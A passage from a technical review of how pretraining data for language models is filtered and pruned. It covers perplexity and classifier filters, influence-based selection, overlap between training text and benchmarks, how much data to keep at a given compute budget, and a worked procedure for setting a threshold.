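Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models on six language classification tasks. A model trained on data pruned with EL2N had the highest average accuracy on all six, even though pruning by perplexity had given better results on held-out text. Several of the gaps in accuracy are no larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs, but the results are a reason to doubt that held-out perplexity is the right measure of a pruned dataset.

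### Small reference models and different corpora

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues judged pruning by task scores instead, in *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024). For each of two datasets, they trained a reference model with 125 million parameters on 26 billion tokens, used it to prune the rest, and trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the pruned data, at 20 tokens per parameter. The datasets were the Pile, which draws on 22 sources and is 16% general web text, and Dolma, which is 81% Common Crawl.

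Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, while keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma. The table shows average scores over 33 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect.

| Dataset | Parameters | Average, full dataset | Average, pruned | Symbolic problems, full dataset | Symbolic problems, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1 billion | 13.73 | 15.62 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
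| The Pile | 3 billion | 18.63 | 20.67 | 4.88 | 2.91 |
| Dolma | 1 billion | 13.84 | 15.35 | 3.58 | 3.44 |
| Dolma | 3 billion | 19.20 | 19.79 | 4.40 | 3.30 |

A small model can choose training data for a model more than 20 times its size. Models trained on unpruned data needed 1.14 to 1.45 times as many steps to reach the same average test score. Choosing the best of several settings with the same tests that measure the gain makes the gain look larger, but Ankner and colleagues found that settings chosen for the smaller models also worked for the larger ones.

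Pruning also changed the mixture of sources. On the Pile, it nearly doubled the shares of two large web collections and cut those of PubMed Central, ArXiv and GitHub by at least two thirds. The loss of scientific text and code may be why scores on symbolic problems fell in all four comparisons. Some of the improvement could also come from having more web text rather than harder text. Pruning each source separately, so that the mixture stays the same, would distinguish these two effects.

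Pruning worsened perplexity on held-out text from the original dataset even as it improved the average task score. For the 1-billion-parameter models, perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma. This is unsurprising because a pruned dataset is no longer a fair sample of the original. It is less clear why Marion and colleagues found a small improvement on the same kind of measure. They used one source of text and a much larger reference model, and either difference could matter.

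When training ran five times longer than usual, the gain from pruning for the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 1.51 points to 0.84 on Dolma, but only from 1.89 to 1.74 on the Pile. When data was scarce, pruning still helped as long as the full dataset needed no more than two passes, which meant four passes over the half kept after pruning.

### Training a classifier to choose documents

Another approach is to show a classifier examples of good text and keep the web pages it rates as most similar. In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with other filters while keeping the model and training procedure the same. Their classifier, fastText, is a simple program that rates a document from its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions with answers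 and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were ordinary web pages.

The table gives results for 1.4-billion-parameter models, averaged over 22 tasks on the same kind of scale from guessing to perfect.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| Pages that many others link to | 26.1 |
| SemDeDup | 27.1 |
| Classifier using document embeddings | 27.2 |
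| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Tokens usually among the model's top guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Here the perplexity filter kept low-perplexity text, which was the worst choice in Marion and colleagues' experiment. The reference model probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, so pages with low perplexity were those that resembled these sources, whereas under a model trained on web text they are pages that resemble the rest of the web.

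The examples given to fastText mattered more than the type of filter. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, using the instructions and forum posts as positive examples gave a score of 41.0, while using Wikipedia gave 35.7. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% (39.8) or 20% (38.7). Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing a filter.

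Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the filtered dataset, with some code and mathematics added. It scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. They say they could not properly measure variation between random seeds, but a difference of five points between sets of positive examples is large for this kind of comparison. The filtered dataset still contains many copies. Removing all near-duplicates would shrink it from 3.8 trillion tokens to about 1 trillion, so a long run would repeat more text than one would expect from the token count.

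Penedo and colleagues built a similar filter to make FineWeb-Edu, but used a language model to supply the examples. They had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings from document embeddings. Applying this model to 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU hours. Keeping only pages rated 3 or higher left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

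With 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, the filter raised MMLU accuracy from 33% to 37% and ARC accuracy from 46% to 57%. Neither dataset had to be repeated to supply that many tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had lower perplexity on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but higher perplexity on social media and broad collections of web pages. The filter also increased the share of pages about education and history and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel.

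Developers still use the dataset; *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a model trained partly on it. But these gains come from training runs of a fixed length, and the comparison of filtered and unfiltered Common Crawl in the first section suggests that they may not last with much more compute.

### What the classifier selects

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, that such a filter works only partly by finding web pages that resemble the positive examples. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with several positive sets. For most of these sets, stricter filtering kept raising accuracy on ARC's easier questions. But the loss on text from the positive set itself fell at first and then rose, sometimes above the loss of a model trained on unfiltered text.

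The explanation lies in how classifiers work. A perfect classifier, trained on equal numbers of positive examples and web pages, gives a page the score

score = r/(1 + r)

where r is how common that kind of page is in the positive set divided by how common it is on the web. Suppose encyclopedia-style pages make up 10% of the positive set and 5% of the web, so r is 2 and the score is 0.67. Worked science problems make up 1% of the positive set and 0.01% of the web, so r is 100 and the score is 0.99. A strict filter keeps the science problems and discards the encyclopedia pages, even though the latter are ten times more common in the positive set. A model trained on the result will then predict a tenth of the positive set badly.

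Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one positive set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the closest to the benchmark questions. They argue that the filter helps mainly by removing bad pages, including pages similar to the positive examples that most resemble ordinary web text.

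They also report that filtered data can be better than the high-quality data it imitates. To get enough high-quality text, they used a classifier to select the best 20% of the web pages. They then used that selection as the positive set for a second classifier and kept the top 1% of pages it ranked. Training on the 1% gave an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for the 20%. However, the "high-quality" set was itself filtered web text, so the result may show more about strict and loose filters than about whether filtered web pages can replace good books.

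A higher task score after filtering is a real improvement, but it doesn't prove that the model has become better at good text in general. In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues chose web pages with a method that matches the whole positive set as closely as possible. This lowered the loss on that set but gave lower task accuracy than the classifier, except when the positive set consisted of the benchmark's own questions. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a related finding by Gao from 2021 that aggressive filtering could hurt a wide range of tasks because the filter's measure of quality was unrepresentative.

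### Documents that reveal or change what a model can do

Newer methods try to measure a document's usefulness without first deciding what good text looks like. In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that better models predict some documents better than weaker models do, while on other documents the ranking is almost random. They ranked six Llama models by average benchmark score. A document's score is the share of the 15 possible model pairs in which the better model has the lower loss, so 12 such pairs give a score of 0.8.

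This may avoid the main weakness of perplexity. A list of random part numbers has high perplexity for every model, so the better model should predict it more accurately in only about half the pairs. A page of facts should score higher, because better models tend to have learned more of them. Shum and colleagues scored 900,000 documents, trained a fastText classifier to distinguish about 200,000 of the highest-scoring documents from 200,000 of the lowest-scoring, and used it to keep 10% of a large web dataset.

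A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion selected tokens did better than one trained on the whole pool of 300 billion, with a tenth of the compute. At equal training length, selection raised the average score on 15 tasks by 3.1 points over random selection. On a smaller group of tasks, it also beat the DCLM filter by about 2 points. Loss on mathematical text and code was almost a fifth lower than with random selection, which is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond multiple-choice tests.

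The method is sensitive to the choice of models. When Shum and colleagues ranked models from several different families in early trials, the selected data was no better than randomly chosen data. They think this is because base models respond differently to the same question format, which makes their benchmark ranking unreliable.

Influence-based methods estimate how training on a document would change the loss on some chosen target text. If g is the document's gradient, t is the gradient of the target loss and η is the learning rate, one simple update on the document changes the target loss by about

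change in target loss = −η × (g · t)

A document helps if its gradient points in a similar direction to the target's. The RNA score in the previous section instead rewarded sequences that changed the model strongly in any direction. More exact versions of this comparison also account for the curvature of the loss. *TiKMiX* (2025) says that calculating them for every example takes too much computation in large-scale pretraining, so it estimates the influence of whole groups of documents instead.

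MATES, another influence-based method, trains a small model to predict each document's influence. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) argues that the small model limits MATES's accuracy, and warns that relying too much on influence can make the data less diverse. *BLISS* (2025) objects that measuring the effect of one update misses effects that accumulate over a full run, and trains its scoring model to account for later updates as well. Shum and colleagues' method beat MATES on C4, but they took the MATES results from its own paper instead of rerunning it. This is weak evidence against influence-based selection as a whole.

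Researchers can also improve an ordinary classifier by measuring which text improves a language model and using that text as positive examples. *MiniCPM4* (2025) takes this approach on the principle that such text should also teach a classifier what to keep. It still filters with fastText, since a larger classifier would take much more compute to run on trillions of tokens.

### Word overlap with the tests

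Benchmarks influenced the design of most of these filters. Li and colleagues chose their positive examples and threshold by task scores, and Penedo and colleagues chose theirs partly by the balance between different tests. A filter tuned this way could favour text that resembles the tests. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that similarity in vocabulary alone explains the scores to a large extent.

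Their measure uses only word frequencies:

mismatch = −(Q₁ log₂ P₁ + Q₂ log₂ P₂ + …)

Q₁ is word 1's share of the test's words, and P₁ is its share of the training data. A word that makes up 1% of a test and 0.1% of the training data adds 0.10 bits. If it also made up 1% of the training data, it would add only 0.07 bits.

Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes on DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and C4, plus a fourth dataset at the smallest size. On all ten tests, datasets with a lower mismatch gave higher accuracy. Models trained on the older C4 scored higher than those trained on either newer dataset on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, and PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, and C4's words also matched those two tests better. This is only a correlation, because the datasets differ in much more than vocabulary.

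They then tested the effect directly by keeping the 20% of documents whose words best matched those in seven tests. The table shows average accuracy over three training seeds for models trained on 70 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. DSIR is an older method that selects documents by the frequencies of words and short phrases in the target text.

| Parameters | Selection | Seven targeted tests | Four other tests |
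|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion | Random | 59.12 | 42.60 |
| 1.34 billion | DSIR | 60.15 | 41.14 |
| 1.34 billion | Matching words | 61.85 | 43.40 |
| 3.33 billion | Random | 62.80 | 44.85 |
| 3.33 billion | DSIR | 62.77 | 43.39 |
| 3.33 billion | Matching words | 64.64 | 45.61 |

Matching words raised the targeted scores by 1.8 to 2.7 points. The other scores rose by about 0.8 points, which is not clearly more than the variation between seeds. A developer who looked only at the seven targeted tests would have overestimated how much the model improved.

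Copied test questions explain little of this. With DCLM as the source, matching words raised the smaller model's targeted average by 4.13 points. After Kim and colleagues removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with the tests and trained again, 3.40 points of the gain remained. A gain from matching vocabulary can still be worthwhile, because text that uses the words of science questions probably teaches some science. How much of the gain comes from that can't be determined from word frequencies. The measure also failed to rank the datasets correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

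Several checks can show whether a filter has improved a model generally or only fitted it to the benchmarks:

- **Unused tasks.** Include tasks that played no part in choosing the filter, its positive examples or its threshold. The four other tests in the table do this.
- **Loss on several kinds of text.** Measure it on good text that did not serve as positive examples, on code and mathematics, and on the original pool. A fall on one and a rise on another shows what the filter traded away.
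- **A random control.** Train on a random subset of the same size for the same number of tokens, with several seeds. Otherwise, noise or a different number of repeats can look like an effect of the filter.
- **Copied questions.** Search the kept text for test questions, remove them and train again. When Li and colleagues did this for MMLU, accuracy went from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions don't explain their result.
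- **Vocabulary.** Compare word frequencies in the full and filtered data with those in each test. If accuracy rises only where the match improves, the gain may not carry over to other tasks.
- **Reworded questions.** Ask the same questions in different words. A gain that depends on the exact wording should shrink.

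## How much to keep at a given compute budget

After a filter ranks the documents in a pool, the developer has to decide how many to keep, and the best cutoff depends on the compute budget. A stricter cutoff raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. In a short training run, a strict selection supplies enough fresh text and usually gives the best model. A longer run has to repeat that selection, and each further pass adds less. Eventually, the model gains more from new text just below the cutoff than from another pass over the best text. A threshold copied from a published dataset may therefore suit a much shorter or longer run than the developer's.

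### An early law for image-text data

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this trade-off with CLIP image-caption models. Their pool held 128 million captioned images, and a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions best matched the images. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered data had an average accuracy across 18 tasks 7.5 points higher than models trained on the full pool. Beyond about 450 million samples, the full pool did better. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each image about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model trained on the full pool.

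To predict such crossovers, they started from a power law in the number of samples seen, n:

error = a × n^b + d

The exponent b is negative, and a larger size means that the error falls faster. In their fits it was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. They then assumed that b halves in size after every τ repeats:

b on pass k + 1 = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

For example, if the half-life τ is four repeats, the best tenth of the data has an exponent of −0.09 on its fifth pass, so it is less useful than the fourth-best tenth on its first pass. The measured crossover also came after the fourth pass.

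Goyal and colleagues fitted each tenth of the pool separately, then used the fits to predict the results of combining tenths. For accuracy on ImageNet, the best choice was the top 10% of the pool up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Test runs at 32 million and 640 million samples matched these predictions.

The numbers don't apply to text. CLIP compares each image with the captions of other images in the same batch, so a repeated image is compared with new captions and probably stays useful for more repetitions than text does. The law also has no term for model size, which matters a lot in the language experiments below.

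### Repeating strict text or using a looser set

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained language models on a loosely filtered dataset and a strictly filtered one. The looser set was RefinedWeb, which is Common Crawl cleaned with simple rules. The stricter set was DCLM-Baseline, the top tenth of RefinedWeb according to a fastText classifier. Ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch on RefinedWeb at several compute budgets, provided that they raised weight decay.

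The table shows how weight decay affected the scores of a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Each score is an average over 22 tasks.

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten epochs. Fang and colleagues suggest scaling weight decay with the square root of the number of epochs, but at ten epochs that would about triple it, and doubling worked better than tripling.

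This comparison made only one pass over the looser set, so it doesn't show how the two sets would compare in a longer run, where a developer with more compute would repeat both. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb would beat heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline. They also found that training on the strict set could give worse results than a single pass over RefinedWeb when the strict set had too few unique tokens for the model's size.

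### Looser cuts for larger budgets, even without repeats

Repetition may not be the only reason to loosen a filter. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%. Although no run repeated any text, the best share still grew with compute, roughly as

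best share (in %) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

By this formula, the best share of the data to keep is 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 13% at 10²². The paper suggests that larger models can learn from noisier and more diverse text. The formula applies to runs that split compute optimally between parameters and tokens. When model size was fixed and training ran longer, the best share grew much more slowly.

In a similar experiment with classifier-based filters, Nait Saada and colleagues saw no clear trend in the best share to keep as compute grew, once they allowed for noise. They suspect that Mizrahi and colleagues relied too much on extrapolation. Alternatively, Nait Saada and colleagues' runs may have been too small to show a trend. Their largest listed setting, 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and Mizrahi and colleagues also found that the top 3% stayed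 best up to about 10²¹. The two results therefore hardly conflict, but the evidence for a shift in the best share rests on a narrow range of compute.

### When no filter wins

Mohri and colleagues took the argument to its limit in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, the comparison of filtered and unfiltered text from the first section, by placing no limit on training. Their 670-million-token pool was a random sample of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, and they filtered it in five ways:

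| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Not too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three rules and others) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplicated and put through a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models from 15 million parameters upward on each version, tuning the number of updates and the weight decay, and gave every run its own learning-rate schedule. They judged each dataset by the lowest loss that training on it could achieve, averaged over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts. All three consist of filtered or generated text, so the test did not favour the unfiltered pool.

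For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool beat all five filters after enough training, and it did so earlier for larger models. The best result was a loss of 3.37 for a 1-billion-parameter model. For the 15-million-parameter model, the pool showed no sign of catching up with any filter except DCLM-Baseline, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes.

DCLM-Baseline left only 14 million tokens, arguably too few for any of the larger models, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, as many as the filter would keep from a pool seven times larger. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. But data was extremely scarce in all of these tests. Even the full pool had less than one unique token per parameter for the 1-billion-parameter model, whereas an ordinary run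 has 20 or more.

To test whether the result holds with more data, they enlarged the pool and compared it with RefinedWeb alone. The table shows how much training on the pool the 1-billion-parameter model needed to beat the best result it could reach on RefinedWeb alone at any training length.

| Pool | Passes needed | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | 0.7 billion |
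| 2 billion | About 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | About 10 | 100 billion |

A pool 15 times larger took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model could beat RefinedWeb with the smallest pool but not with the 10-billion-token pool.

Mohri and colleagues then projected the crossover for all 240 trillion tokens, once with 600 training tokens per parameter and once with four epochs. Both projections gave about 10³⁰ operations. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest training runs and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

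The agreement between the two methods is only partly reassuring, because they imply model sizes that differ by a factor of ten. By the usual formula C = 6ND, 10³⁰ operations means a model with about 17 trillion parameters at 600 tokens per parameter, but about 170 trillion at four epochs. The projection also extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude, since the longest runs took about three days on eight processors, which is at most about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Each model size contributes only one point to the fitted line, so its close fit is weak evidence. There is good evidence that a crossover exists in small pools, but its estimated location for the full web is closer to a guess.

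Duplicates add to the uncertainty, because a sample of about 1/360,000 of the full pool contains few of them. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from one set of crawl files and 83% when they used 20 times as many. RefinedWeb had fewer duplicates, but their share also grew. Filtered sets may therefore run out of distinct text sooner than the small samples suggest, which would favour the full pool. But the full pool also contains duplicates, and the damage they do could favour filtering. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but they did not test this.

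### Junk text and the role of capacity

Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model can tolerate by adding two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. One was random sequences of 10,000 invented words, each a string of three to eight random letters. The other was additional web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times the size of the pool.

Adding either shuffled documents or random strings made the 15-million-parameter model worse, whatever the amount. In larger models, the gap with training on the pool alone narrowed. With 330 million parameters and about 11 billion training tokens, models given shuffled documents outperformed the one trained on the pool alone, except at the largest amount. Random strings mostly stopped doing harm, and a small amount gave a slight improvement.

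Shuffled documents still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Adding them also reduces repetition. Over 11 billion training tokens, each pool document appears about 16 times if the model trains on the pool alone, but about 5 times if shuffled text makes up two thirds of the data. Some of the gain may therefore come from less memorisation rather than from anything in the shuffled text. The gain disappeared for the first token of a document, where there are no earlier words to show whether the document is shuffled.

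Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simple linear model. It predicts outputs by multiplying inputs by a matrix of rank r, which means that it can learn at most r independent patterns. The data comes from k tasks with one pattern each, and the inputs always reveal which task an example belongs to. Each pattern has a singular value σ, which is larger if the pattern is stronger or its task more common. With the patterns in order of σ, the lowest possible error is

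error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₖ + noise

The model learns only the r most important patterns. Suppose half the data is junk with its own pattern, and two useful tasks make up 30% and 20%. If the patterns are equally strong and don't overlap, the values of σ² are proportional to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rank | Learned from all the data | Learned after removing the junk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Junk | First useful task |
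| 2 | Junk and first useful task | Both useful tasks |
| 3 | Everything | Both useful tasks |

Filtering helps rank-1 and rank-2 models, which otherwise waste capacity on junk, but makes no difference at rank 3. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it explains why junk stops hurting large models but not why unfiltered text improves them. The improvement must come from useful content in the rejected documents, less repetition, or both.

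Mohri and colleagues also cite a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that fits this explanation. In experiments with synthetic data, junk data significantly reduced the amount of knowledge a model could store. Developers who need a small model to store as much as possible have more reason to filter than those training a very large one.

False statements are a different problem, because more capacity doesn't help a model that learns the wrong answer. Mohri and colleagues analyse a predictor that answers each question according to the share of similar training text that gives each answer. If p is the share that gives the right answer, a filter lowers the loss by

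improvement = −ln(p + (1 − p) × w/c)

where w is the share of wrong text that the filter keeps and c is the share of correct text that it keeps. If 90% of the text is right and the filter keeps 50% of the correct text but only 10% of the wrong text, the loss falls by 0.08. A strict filter that happened to keep 2% of the correct text and 3% of the wrong text would raise it by 0.05.

To estimate p, they searched Common Crawl for documents about exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. That makes p about 0.94, so even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.07. But they chose subjects with rare keywords, and false claims could be much more common in text about, say, diets or elections.

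### Rankings that change with scale

A broader study supports the point that small tests can lead to the wrong choice of dataset. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 with filters and 9 with text rewritten by a language model. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a separate scaling law for each dataset.

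Every constant in the scaling law changed with the data, including the exponents. The fitted curves often crossed, so the dataset with the lowest loss at a small scale was not always the best at a larger one. The ranking of datasets also depended on whether compute, data or model size was the limit. At the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

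The size of these differences is doubtful. For one deduplicated dataset, the fitted lower limit on the loss is 0.05, which would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, whereas the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 1.82. The runs by Ardalani and colleagues evidently did not determine all the constants well, and the resulting errors in predicted loss grow as the curves extend far beyond the largest runs. The crossings are a good reason to test a filter at more than one scale, but they don't reliably show where the best dataset changes.

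### Alternatives to a single cut

Besides keeping or discarding documents, a developer can vary how many times the model trains on each one. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided a deduplicated web corpus into six quality bands and varied how much of the training data came from each. If a band is smaller than its share of the run, the model trains on its documents more than once. In one comparison at 850 million parameters, a model that trained on the top 5% of documents about 16 times finished with a higher loss than one that trained on them about 10 times, although their losses had been similar early in training.

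Their law adds up the information that a model gains from each band:

information = f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

Here f is the band's quality, M its number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats, K the length of the run in tokens, and λ a rate that depends on model size. Each repeat adds less than the last. The law, fitted to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, predicted the loss of runs up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens with an average error of 0.15%.

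For a 2.5-billion-parameter model and a training run with as many tokens as the corpus, the best mixture they found took 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of documents, 49% from the next 15%, and 1% from the 20% below that. The model therefore saw the top 5% about 10 times and the next 15% about 3 times. This mixture beat four others in a test. Fang and colleagues similarly gave higher-scoring documents more copies, which raised the average score slightly, from 40.4 to 41.2, in a run with limited data.

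Another option is to keep lower-quality text and label it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes putting a quality tag before each piece of text. Including lower-quality tiers consistently improved results, and the advantage over using only the top tier grew with compute. The linear model above suggests why tags might help, since it depends on being able to tell different kinds of text apart.

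A second filter can also recover good documents that the first one ranked too low. In *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), text from just below the top tier gave better results in reasoning and coding after a second filter than the top tier did without one, at every compute budget tested. Applying the second filter to the top tier too might have worked even better, so this is mainly evidence that a single score misses useful text.

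### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has a pool of 1 trillion tokens and wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, or 71 per parameter. Training takes 2.1 × 10²² operations. The main options for filtering the pool are a filter like RefinedWeb's, which keeps 13% of it, and one like DCLM-Baseline's, which keeps 2.1%.

Chai and Xiong's formula puts the critical epoch count, at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one, at 2.7 × 71^0.24, or about 7.5. The run would reach this count if the developer kept 6.7% of the pool. The table also shows their estimate of the harm from repetition, and how much fresh text each run would be equivalent to under Muennighoff and colleagues' older formula.

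| Share kept | Unique tokens | Epochs | Cost of repetition (bits per byte) | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 billion | 1 | 0 | 500 billion |
| 13% | 130 billion | 3.8 | 0.003 | 470 billion |
| 6.7% | 67 billion | 7.5 | 0.013 | 420 billion |
| 2.1% | 21 billion | 23.8 | 0.18 | 270 billion |

Keeping 13% of the data means repeating it far fewer times than the critical count, and both formulas predict that this barely raises the loss. Keeping 2.1% pushes the repetitions far above that count, where the formulas give very different estimates. Under the scaling law in the first section, having 270 billion fresh tokens instead of 500 billion raises the loss by only about 0.03. Chai and Xiong's formula gives an increase of about 0.5 in the same units, assuming four bytes per token, and no plausible gain in quality would make up for that.

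The truth probably lies between the two estimates. Chai and Xiong's extrapolates from models at most a twentieth of this size, trained for up to 16 epochs without weight decay, while the older formula ignores any harm from repetition. Fang and colleagues found that ten epochs of strictly filtered text can work with enough weight decay, but they did not test 24 epochs. Near-copies would make the repetition worse. If they made up a third of the 21 billion tokens, the model would see each distinct document about 36 times instead of 24.

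The rule from Mizrahi and colleagues seems to support using the strict filter. At this budget, it gives a keep rate of 15%, but their pools had already been cleaned. If cleaning removes 87% of the raw text, keeping 15% of the remainder leaves about 2% of the original pool. Keeping that little would be a good choice with unlimited fresh text, which this developer doesn't have.

Keeping everything is also a poor choice here, because the run covers only half the pool. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, unfiltered text needed more passes as the pool grew. A rough interpolation between their 1-billion-parameter result and their projection suggests that, for a trillion-token pool, unfiltered text overtakes filtered text at about 10²⁵ operations, several hundred times this budget.

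The developer should therefore start from the 13% filter and test whether one nearer 7% does better. Repeating the best documents more often may also help. For instance, 7.5 passes over the best 21 billion tokens and about 3 over the other 109 billion would supply enough tokens for the run.

### Setting the threshold

1. Fix the model size and the number of training tokens, and calculate the critical epoch count from their ratio.
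2. Remove duplicates from the pool, then count the unique tokens left at several thresholds. Divide the training tokens by each count to get the number of epochs.
3. Set aside thresholds that go far beyond the critical count. Include at least one loose enough to need only one or two epochs.
4. Test the remaining thresholds in a smaller version of the run. Shrink the model, the pool and the training tokens by the same factor, so that the epochs and the unique tokens per parameter stay the same. In the example, a 700-million-parameter model, a 100-billion-token pool and 50 billion training tokens would take 1% of the compute. If duplicates remain, keep or drop each group of copies as a whole when sampling the pool, as Fang and colleagues did, because ordinary random sampling hides them.
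5. Tune weight decay separately for each threshold. Otherwise the test will favour the looser ones, which repeat less.
6. Repeat the test at a second size. If the best threshold becomes looser as the model grows, or if two thresholds are nearly tied, choose the looser one for the full run.
7. Go back to the first step if the budget changes.
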